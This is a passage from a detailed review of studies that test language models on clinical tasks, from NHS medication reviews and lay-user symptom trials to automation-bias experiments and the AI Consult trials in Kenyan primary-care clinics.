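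Some of the overconfidence may come from the prompt. It asked for specific actions that directly resolve a problem, and it didn't allow the system to refer a patient to a specialist unless it also stated what needed to happen. In several cases, the clinician objected that the system should have consulted a specialist. The prompt's example of a correct intervention was to stop verapamil immediately, though the patient in that example was taking a beta-blocker. This one example can't be shown to have caused the verapamil error, but a hospital testing its own system should try several prompts before blaming the model.

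#### Harm ratings

A clinician also rated the harm that would probably result if somebody followed the advice without further review. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. Only the verapamil advice could have caused severe harm, and no failure seemed likely to cause a death.

These percentages fit 147 ratings (71, 64, 11 and 1) better than 178, so the clinician may have given one rating per patient. If so, about 4% of the 277 patients would have received advice likely to cause moderate or severe harm.

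The rate of severe harm is much lower than in NOHARM, but NOHARM's raters graded how bad the harm could be, while the NHS clinician graded the likely outcome. The tasks also differ. Normand and colleagues point out that changes to long-term drugs may carry less risk than emergency decisions, whoever makes them.

### Ten identical runs

The researchers ran the system ten times on the same records. An automated grader compared each output with the clinician's findings and scored it from 0 to 1. On average, a patient's best and worst scores were 0.55 apart, and outputs were highly consistent for only 14% of patients. The grader contributed little to this variation, since its own scores varied only about a fifth as much.

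The flags were also unstable, mainly for patients the system had not flagged the first time. It flagged the same patients again in 96.4% of later runs, but left unflagged patients unflagged in only 62.9%. More than a third of the later runs on these patients therefore produced a flag, with nothing new in the record.

#### A reviewer who saw the answer first

The repeated runs also revealed a weakness in the scoring. The clinician read the system's output before deciding what was wrong with the patient, and people tend to move towards an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. If the clinician's verdicts had been independent of the output, they should have matched the run the clinician saw about as often as any other run. They matched that run for 95.7% of patients, while the researchers estimate that they would match a repeat run for 87.8%.

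They treat the gap of about 8 percentage points as the minimum effect of anchoring, because the clinician could also have accepted mistakes that the system makes every time. The gap may be closer to 10 points, because the 8-point estimate assumes that the system had initially cleared all 71 patients, when it had flagged 12 of them.

Anchoring makes the perfect sensitivity especially doubtful. The clinician saw that the system had found nothing to change in 59 patients, and also found nothing in any of them. In a repeat run, the system would have flagged about 22 of the 59, and the clinician agreed with 94.5% of the flags in the run that was reviewed. If the clinician had seen a different output, some of those 22 patients might well have been counted as missed.

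A better design would have two clinicians record their own findings before they see the system's output. Normand and colleagues chose a single unblinded reviewer so they could review more patients in the time they had. Only clinicians who already had access to the data could take part, and the researchers had less than a month between finalising the system and losing access.

#### Complex patients and other models

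The clinician's marks, converted to a 0-to-1 score, averaged 0.83 for patients with up to four drugs and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. These three measures rise together, and none had a clear effect of its own. Combined, they explained only 10% of the variation in scores. A hospital therefore could not make such a system safe just by sending patients with long drug lists to a pharmacist, because many failures would occur in patients with shorter lists.

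Smaller open models did worse. On the automated score, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.46, gpt-oss-20b 0.33, Google's MedGemma 0.24 and the general-purpose Gemma model 0.20. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason lowered its score slightly, to 0.44. The secure environment did not have enough computing power for the largest models available, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2025 and none about those of 2026.

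The researchers also added a line to each record describing the patient as White, Asian or Black, and the average scores were practically identical across the three labels. This suggests that overall quality did not depend on the label, but individual patients may still have received different recommendations under different labels.

### Why the records contained no answer key

Normand and colleagues needed a clinician to supply the right answers because the coded records could not. British practices use codes for the outcome of a medication review, but these codes barely predicted whether a patient's drugs would change. The share of drugs changed within three months was nearly the same after reviews coded as recommending a stop and reviews coded as recommending no change (30.8% and 30.2%). Using longer or shorter periods did not make the codes more informative.

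The fixed safety rules were a better guide, but the clinician still disagreed with them in 30% of 73 cases. The clinician agreed with the rule on anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with ulcers in all 9 cases, but with the rule on liver tests for patients taking methotrexate, an arthritis drug, in only 5 of 10. In 20 of the 22 disagreements, the clinician found that the patient flagged by the rule did need attention, but for a different problem.

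The system did far better against these rules than against the clinician's full assessment. In 52 cases where the clinician had confirmed the rule's warning, the system identified that problem and proposed a suitable intervention in 40 (77%). Against the full assessment, it got everything right in only 34% of patients with a problem. The full assessment is a harder test because it covers every problem a patient has, but patients need all of their problems dealt with. A hospital that tested the system only on fixed rules would have greatly overestimated how well it does this.

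Coded records also omit facts that any doctor would assume. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her medication list, and the system urged that she start it. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably from a hospital clinic. The records would also have lacked free text, so the system would not have received the nurse's note about the frailty of the 71-year-old woman with high potassium unless someone had also entered a code for it. A fuller record could therefore prevent some of the failures.

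### What a flag means in another population

The clinician confirmed 206 of the system's 218 flags. This share, the positive predictive value, was high partly because three-quarters of the patients had a problem. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have one:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a practice ran the system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a problem, and sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the study, the system would flag all 100 and about 152 of the other 900, so only about 40% of its flags would be correct.

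| Group | Patients with a problem | Specificity | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 patients in the study | 74.4% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| A practice where problems are rarer | 10% | 83.1% | 40% |
| The researchers' estimate for the general adult population | 41.5% | 92.3% | 90.2% |

Normand and colleagues based their population estimate on 95 of the randomly chosen patients without an indicator. The clinician confirmed 46 of 51 flags and found no missed problems in the other 44 patients. The researchers then weighted these results by the system's flag rate in that population, 46.3%. Specificity was higher than in the main sample, probably because ordinary patients are easier to clear, so it can also change with the mix of patients.

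The estimate implies that about four in ten adults need a change to their medication, whereas eight of the fixed safety rules together catch about 0.14% of adults at any one time. A clinician would count many problems that eight rules don't cover, but the 41.5% comes from a single reviewer who had already seen the flags. If a stricter reviewer found real problems in only 10% of adults, the flagging rate would still be 46.3%, so at most 22% of the flags could be right (10 / 46.3). With either reviewer, a practice with 10,000 adult patients would get about 4,600 flags to review.

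### Later studies on real records

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of the NHS study's main weaknesses by including the free-text documents and having reviewers answer before they saw any output. The records came from 811 patients whom a Munich university hospital had treated for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that often needs successive treatments over many years. The median patient had 55 documents. Two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions about 100 of the patients, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements, which left 469 questions with an agreed answer.

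The model was again gpt-oss-120b, this time working as an agent that planned its searches, called tools and kept track of what information was still missing. Its answers matched the experts' 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% when the same model received as much of the record as would fit in its prompt. The benefit was largest on the hardest questions, which required combining evidence from many documents and dates. The agent scored 65.1% on these, and the other methods scored between 48.9% and 55.7%. Most of the improvement came from written instructions for each type of question, and removing any other component lowered the score by at most 0.4 points.

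In one run, 33 of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the disagreements between oncologists, even though the overall rates were similar. The agent made errors in 12.2% of its answers, and the oncologists had disagreed with each other on 13.6% of the questions. Each disagreement involves two oncologists, so if one of them was wrong each time, a single oncologist made a significant error in about 1.3% of answers, compared with 7.0% for the agent.

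The answer key produced by blind review of the records was also imperfect. Among the 115 answers that differed from the key, the senior haematologist judged that the agent was right and the key wrong in 11, and that both were defensible in another 39. The agent's overall score varied little over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This is consistent with the large swings for single patients in the NHS study, because an average over hundreds of questions can be stable even when individual answers change.

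Newer models can also be tested against the decisions of tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. These decisions do not depend on the model's output. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* compares several OpenAI models with a board's decisions for 106 liver cancer patients. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 suggested the correct treatment for 72.6% of patients and a wrong one for 13.2%. The older o3 was correct for 84.0% and wrong for 10.4%, while version 4 was correct for 51.9% and wrong for 30.2%. The difference between GPT-5.4 and o3 was not statistically significant, so the clear improvement was from version 4 to o3. A pilot study of ChatGPT in cancers of the digestive system, *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, found that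 disagreements with the board were concentrated in complex cases and that answers varied between runs.

Newer agents can still misread a chart. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents in an electronic record system, GPT-5.5 clearly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, although the two reached wrong conclusions about equally often. Claude more often contradicted the chart or left out a number the task required. In one case it said a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a common type of acid-reducing drug, when the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better, it also made many more tool calls, so it may have read more of the record before answering.

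## Randomised experiments with doctors and lay users

Tests on stored records end with the system's answer. In real use, the user has to supply the facts that matter, the model has to answer well, and the user has to act on the answer. The doctor of the 71-year-old woman with a potassium of 6.1 might ask only whether she can stay on metformin, and get a correct answer that never mentions potassium. Or the doctor might ask about the potassium, read that the test needs to be repeated within a day, and book it for next week.

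Experiments can measure all three steps together by randomly assigning some people to use a model and others to work without one. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation on average, so a difference in their decisions should come from the model.

### An experiment with 101 doctors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, the paper behind the NOHARM benchmark, added such an experiment to the 2026 version. In April 2026, 101 US doctors in general internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. They did two cases under each of three conditions:

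- conventional resources, meaning internet search and medical reference works but no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4, which was then the strongest model on the benchmark with a similar prompt
- any resource they liked, including commercial clinical AI products

In this crossover design, every doctor works under every condition, so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out. The experiment produced 606 plans, 202 per condition. The grader that had scored the models also scored these plans, using the same severity-weighted F1, which falls when a plan omits needed actions or includes harmful ones.

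Plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Doctors with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. Many doctors hardly used the assistant. They sent it at least one message in 222 of the 404 cases in which they could use it, and averaged 1.8 messages in those 222 cases. Doctors who sent more messages did not write better plans.

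In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctor then left out. Doctors also thought of actions that GPT-5.4 missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions in the chats.

The woman with high potassium shows how this can happen. The scores below use the same invented ratings as before.

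| Plan | Repeat potassium | ECG | Stop ramipril | Stop metformin | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | No | Yes | No | 79% |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 90% |
| Both combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 99% |
| Both combined, plus spironolactone from the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 79% |

In the last row, one dangerous suggestion cancels the whole gain over the doctor's own plan. Accepting every suggestion therefore improves the plan only if the assistant rarely recommends something harmful. That was true of GPT-5.4 on average in these cases, but a doctor who copied every suggestion would not catch the harmful ones.

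The gap between doctors and models may also be smaller than it looks. Eight language models proposed the actions on the scoring lists, so the lists may favour thorough plans like those that models write. A doctor may have had a good reason for ignoring a suggestion, or may have thought a routine follow-up visit too obvious to mention, although the instructions asked for a complete plan.

### Assigned arm and actual use

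In their main analysis, Wu and colleagues compared plans by the condition the doctor was assigned to, whether or not the doctor used AI (an intention-to-treat analysis). In a second analysis, they compared plans by actual use. They counted a plan as AI-assisted if the doctor sent the assistant a message or reported using another AI tool, and put all other plans in the comparison group. The difference between the groups was larger in the second analysis.

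Comparing doctors who used AI with those who didn't gives weaker evidence, because the doctors chose whether to use it. Suppose half of a group of doctors are highly skilled and score 70, the other half score 50, and AI has no effect. If 80% of the skilled doctors and 20% of the others use it, users will average 66 and non-users 54, a 12-point gap due entirely to who chose to use AI. The comparison can also make AI look less helpful than it is, if doctors use it mainly for the cases they find hardest. The researchers adjusted for experience, specialty and earlier AI use, but they still call this analysis exploratory and non-causal.

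The main analysis, however, dilutes the effect on people who use the tool. If AI raises a user's score by 10 points but only half of the doctors given access use it, the average difference between conditions will be 5 points. Dividing those 5 points by the share of doctors who use the tool recovers the 10, as long as access alone doesn't change the other doctors' scores. For a hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant, the diluted figure is often more relevant, since some of its own doctors will ignore the assistant too.

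### Earlier trials with GPT-4

The first randomised trials used much older models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, ran from November 2023 to April 2024 and assessed decisions about treatment and further tests. Its 92 doctors scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case.

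The scoring in the second trial gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones, so the researchers rated harm separately. They judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. GPT-4 helped the doctors think of more good actions, but there is no sign that it made their plans safer.

### Lay users and ten medical scenarios

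Most patients, unlike doctors, have not been trained to recognise which facts a model needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. One scenario described a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they considered and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

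Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers, based mainly at Oxford, randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

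| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Language models playing the user | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a chatbot, and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which would be the case if, for example, 46% of the control group and 33% of the chatbot users did so.

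#### Where the conversations broke down

The transcripts indicate that part of the loss occurred before the model gave its final advice. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the model had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

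The models made mistakes of their own. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. One model gave an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

The second large loss came between the models' advice and the users' final answers. A relevant condition appeared in roughly two-thirds of the chats but in only about a third of the final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct conditions from those the models mentioned.

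Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the correct course of action only 56% of the time, so better communication alone would still have left many people with the wrong advice. The scoring was strict, because it required an exact match on a five-point scale and counted calling an ambulance instead of going to the emergency department as an error.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well. But the control group worked under the same artificial conditions, so those conditions do not explain why the chatbots failed to help.

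#### Cheaper tests did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether a developer could have foreseen this without recruiting people. They tested the three models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

The researchers then had language models play the user. These simulated users did better than people and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. Their scores only weakly predicted the scenarios in which people would struggle to choose the right action, and did not predict those in which people would struggle to name conditions. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated users could therefore underestimate how often real users go wrong and miss the scenarios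 in which they do.

#### Have newer models been tested?

The study appeared in February 2026, but its data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. In November 2026, *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) still described it as the largest user study of its kind. Newer work covers parts of the question.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. No lay users took part, so the study measures only the models' answers.

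*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment on the first step, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose itself. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, counting an answer as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the top five. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and the model's own.

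Asking questions thus seems to recover much of the information that users leave out. However, only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and Google ran the study on its own product. Breda and colleagues also did not measure what participants decided to do, so users could still fail to act on good advice as often as before.

A closer successor may be a randomised trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, in which lay users got help from either a language model or a search engine. Veeva's registry entry, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, lists the trial as completed, and Syfrah's listing names the model as DeepSeek. The trial's results do not yet appear to be public.

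### Deliberately wrong advice

To measure automation bias directly, researchers have to control when the model's advice is wrong, which the experiments described so far did not do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and had the option of consulting GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

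Doctors who were offered the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. If the errors affected only the 70% who looked at the advice, the average effect on them was around 20 points (14 / 0.7). These doctors scored lower even though they had taken a course on AI, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

However, the 14 points are the difference between doctors given good advice and doctors given bad advice. No group worked without AI, so some of that difference may be because good advice helped the first group. A third group without the model would show how far bad advice pushes doctors below their unaided level.

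*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, tested a remedy for automation bias with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light may work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes itself than on planted ones, because the rating models could make the same mistakes.

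Explanations seem to be a weaker remedy. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, systematically biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both automation bias and its opposite, the neglect of correct advice seen in the NOHARM experiment, in the same doctors. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a retrieval system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

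Doctors who were wrong switched to the system's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the system was wrong. They had some ability to tell when to trust the system, but they made the wrong choice about a third of the time in both situations.

Citations had a strong influence on both.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
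|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was generally sensible, because the system was right far more often when a citation supported its answer. It failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the doctors judged whether a source was supportive, so the table does not prove that citations caused the change. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Every doctor also answered alone first, so some of the overall improvement could come from thinking about the question twice.

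The way a system presents its reasoning may affect how often doctors distrust correct outputs more than how often they trust incorrect ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors distrusted 5% of an agent's correct outputs, compared with 53% of those from a reasoning model that was not an agent. They trusted 24% of the agent's incorrect outputs and 27% of the other model's.

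### Human review as a safeguard

Developers and hospitals often rely on a doctor's review to make an imperfect model safe. Suppose a doctor working alone would be wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and a model in 50, independently of each other. The model could then correct the doctor in 190 cases and mislead the doctor in 40, and both would be wrong in 10. The table shows how many cases would end in a wrong decision under three kinds of review. The first row uses the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured, and the other two use invented rates.

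| Doctor's review | Good advice ignored | Bad advice accepted | Both wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured: adopts 64% of good advice, resists 65% of bad | 68 | 14 | 10 | 92 |
| More sceptical: adopts 40%, resists 90% | 114 | 4 | 10 | 128 |
| More trusting: adopts 90%, resists 30% | 19 | 28 | 10 | 57 |

At the measured rates, doctor and model together make less than half as many errors as the doctor alone, but nearly twice as many as the model alone. Most of the remaining errors occur when the doctor ignores a good recommendation, so telling doctors to be more careful with AI could increase the total. That instruction would still be right if accepting a bad recommendation did more than about four and a half times as much harm as ignoring a good one. This is quite possible when the bad recommendation is a dangerous drug and the ignored one is a diet leaflet.

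The calculation probably undervalues the doctor, because the doctor and the model read the same case in these experiments. In a clinic, the doctor may also know that a patient is frail, or why a colleague prescribed verapamil. The NHS medication reviews failed mostly for lack of this kind of context. But doctors in an experiment may be more vigilant than usual, because they know that someone is checking their answers and they have no patients waiting. Clinicians in Kenya adopted some harmful advice in real consultations.

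Doctors reviewing AI advice are also likely to miss omissions more often than other errors, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. A doctor who reads "start spironolactone" can object to it, but nothing on the screen points to a potassium test that the model never mentioned. Doctors who write down their own plan first have something to compare the advice with. Timing may also matter when the advice is wrong, since *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found doctors more susceptible to wrong advice when they saw it early. But a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised by Bokov and colleagues, found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

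A hospital that relies on staff review as a safeguard can test how well it works. It could give its staff some cases with correct AI advice, some with a planted error and some with an urgent recommendation deleted, then record how often they adopt the advice, reject it or add what is missing. With about 90 cases of each kind, the hospital could estimate each rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider if the same few doctors answered many of the cases.

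## Audits and trials in working clinics

Most of the experiments with doctors and lay users used written cases, so no patient's health depended on the answers. Researchers have to study a system in real consultations to learn what happens to patients. The most thoroughly studied example is AI Consult, a decision support tool at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training rather than a full medical degree. AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

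Researchers have studied the tool with three designs, all while it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | Audit | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July to September 2024 | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| How the advice appeared | When the officer clicked a button | Automatically, marked green, yellow or red | Automatically, marked green, yellow or red |
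| Comparison group | None | Officers without the tool | Officers without the tool |
| Main measure | Doctors' ratings of the advice | Doctors' ratings of the officers' notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |

### Aligned with guidelines and still harmful

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited a random sample of 1,469 consultations in which the officer had asked the tool for comprehensive advice. Thirty Kenyan doctors compared the officer's first notes, the advice and the final notes. The doctors found safety concerns in 37% of the first notes, so the tool had many opportunities to help.

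The doctors found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), 37 of which raised major concerns. They also judged that 1,455 responses (99%) fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses were among those judged to follow the guidelines.

This can happen when the model applies a guideline to a wrong fact. In one consultation it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. If it had gone on to recommend a chest X-ray and a referral, both could have matched the guideline for low oxygen, and the patient would have needed neither. In another case the notes contained "FGC", for "fair general condition", and the model read it as "female genital circumcision". Correct advice about that would have been advice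 for a different patient. (Both cases come from the list of hallucinations, and the paper does not link them to a harmful recommendation.)

A long response can also follow the guidelines on the whole and still be rated harmful because of a single bad item. The most common harmful items were unsuitable drugs, in 54 responses, and the omission of a critical possible diagnosis, in 37. For example, a response can follow every guideline for bronchitis but fail to mention that the patient may have pneumonia.

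Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared fully or partly in the final notes. Helpful advice reduced an existing risk in 118 cases, which by the researchers' count was only 22% of the cases where it could have done so. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

That comparison is probably unfair to the officers. Helpful advice counted as adopted only if the officer changed a plan, but the harmful advice was sometimes just approval of a plan the officer had already written down. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major concerns, most involved omissions of this kind, such as approving a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. In such cases, an officer who ignored the tool would still seem to have adopted its harmful advice. Experiments in which researchers plant errors in the advice provide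 better evidence of automation bias.

Penda's follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice. But the audit had no comparison group, and officers used the tool in only 47% of consultations, perhaps the harder ones. The audit can therefore estimate how often the advice was wrong, but not whether it left patients better or worse off. Even the error rate depends on individual judgment, since most records had only one rater and one of the thirty doctors raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

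### Fewer errors in the notes

In 62% of the audited consultations, the officer changed nothing in response to the advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, though the two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Penda randomly assigned half of the officers in each clinic to have the tool, which left 57 officers with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI.

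| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a drop of about 7 percentage points. If that drop is 12.7% of the original rate, the rate fell from about 57% to 49%. By the panel's standard, officers with AI Consult still made a treatment error in roughly half of their visits.

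Penda assigned AI Consult to officers at random, but those who got it also received coaching from colleagues and regular figures comparing their response to red alerts with their peers'. In the first month, before the coaching and figures began, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. The tool was also slow for part of that month, so technical fixes may explain some of the later improvement. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software, coaching and figures, and a clinic that used the software alone might see less benefit.

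The panel also saw only the notes, so an officer who asked about chest pain but did not write down the answer would appear not to have asked. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect fuller notes. This would fit the finding that errors fell most in history and examination. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors did the rating and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that a model may give better ratings to notes that officers have revised in response to another model's feedback.

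In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded. Patients' behaviour is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality, because those who had received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8% compared with 12%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

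Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no report in which AI Consult created a new danger. In three, it failed to suggest a safer course. One of these involved a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug she should not have had. One infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. The death occurred early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear on the officer's screen.

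### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

The quality of a note is a process measure, meaning it reflects what staff did rather than what happened to the patient. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool's effect on a patient outcome in 16 Penda clinics. The trial was cluster-randomised by officer, meaning that all of an officer's patients were randomly assigned as a group. It included 103 officers.

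The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, slightly in favour of working without AI. After adjustment for clinic and officer, it was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favour of AI.

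#### Why adjustment reversed the direction

The two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. Clinics had about six officers each on average, so chance can easily produce such imbalances. If failures are more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

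An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) | 32 of 800 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 12 of 1,200 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 51 of 2,000 (2.6%) | 44 of 2,000 (2.2%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic but looks worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic with sicker people. Comparing officers within the same clinic removes this distortion. The trial's results fit this explanation, since the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics.

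The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer one, but it doesn't show that the tool works. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the range is from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

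#### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the expert panel again preferred the notes of officers with AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Patients did not clearly benefit, and there are several possible reasons for this.

About 60% of the patients had a fever or infection, and many of these illnesses clear up whatever the officer does. Other benefits may take longer than two weeks to appear. For example, starting a drug for high blood pressure might prevent a stroke ten years later. The notes could also have improved more than the care, because the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record.

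The prescribing data are the best evidence of whether care changed, and they are mixed. Correct antibiotic use did not clearly differ in the group the researchers checked, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure. But across all patients, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, nearly four times what the model cost to run. So officers with AI Consult seem to have changed some prescriptions, though perhaps only to cheaper drugs.

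#### A thousand red alerts

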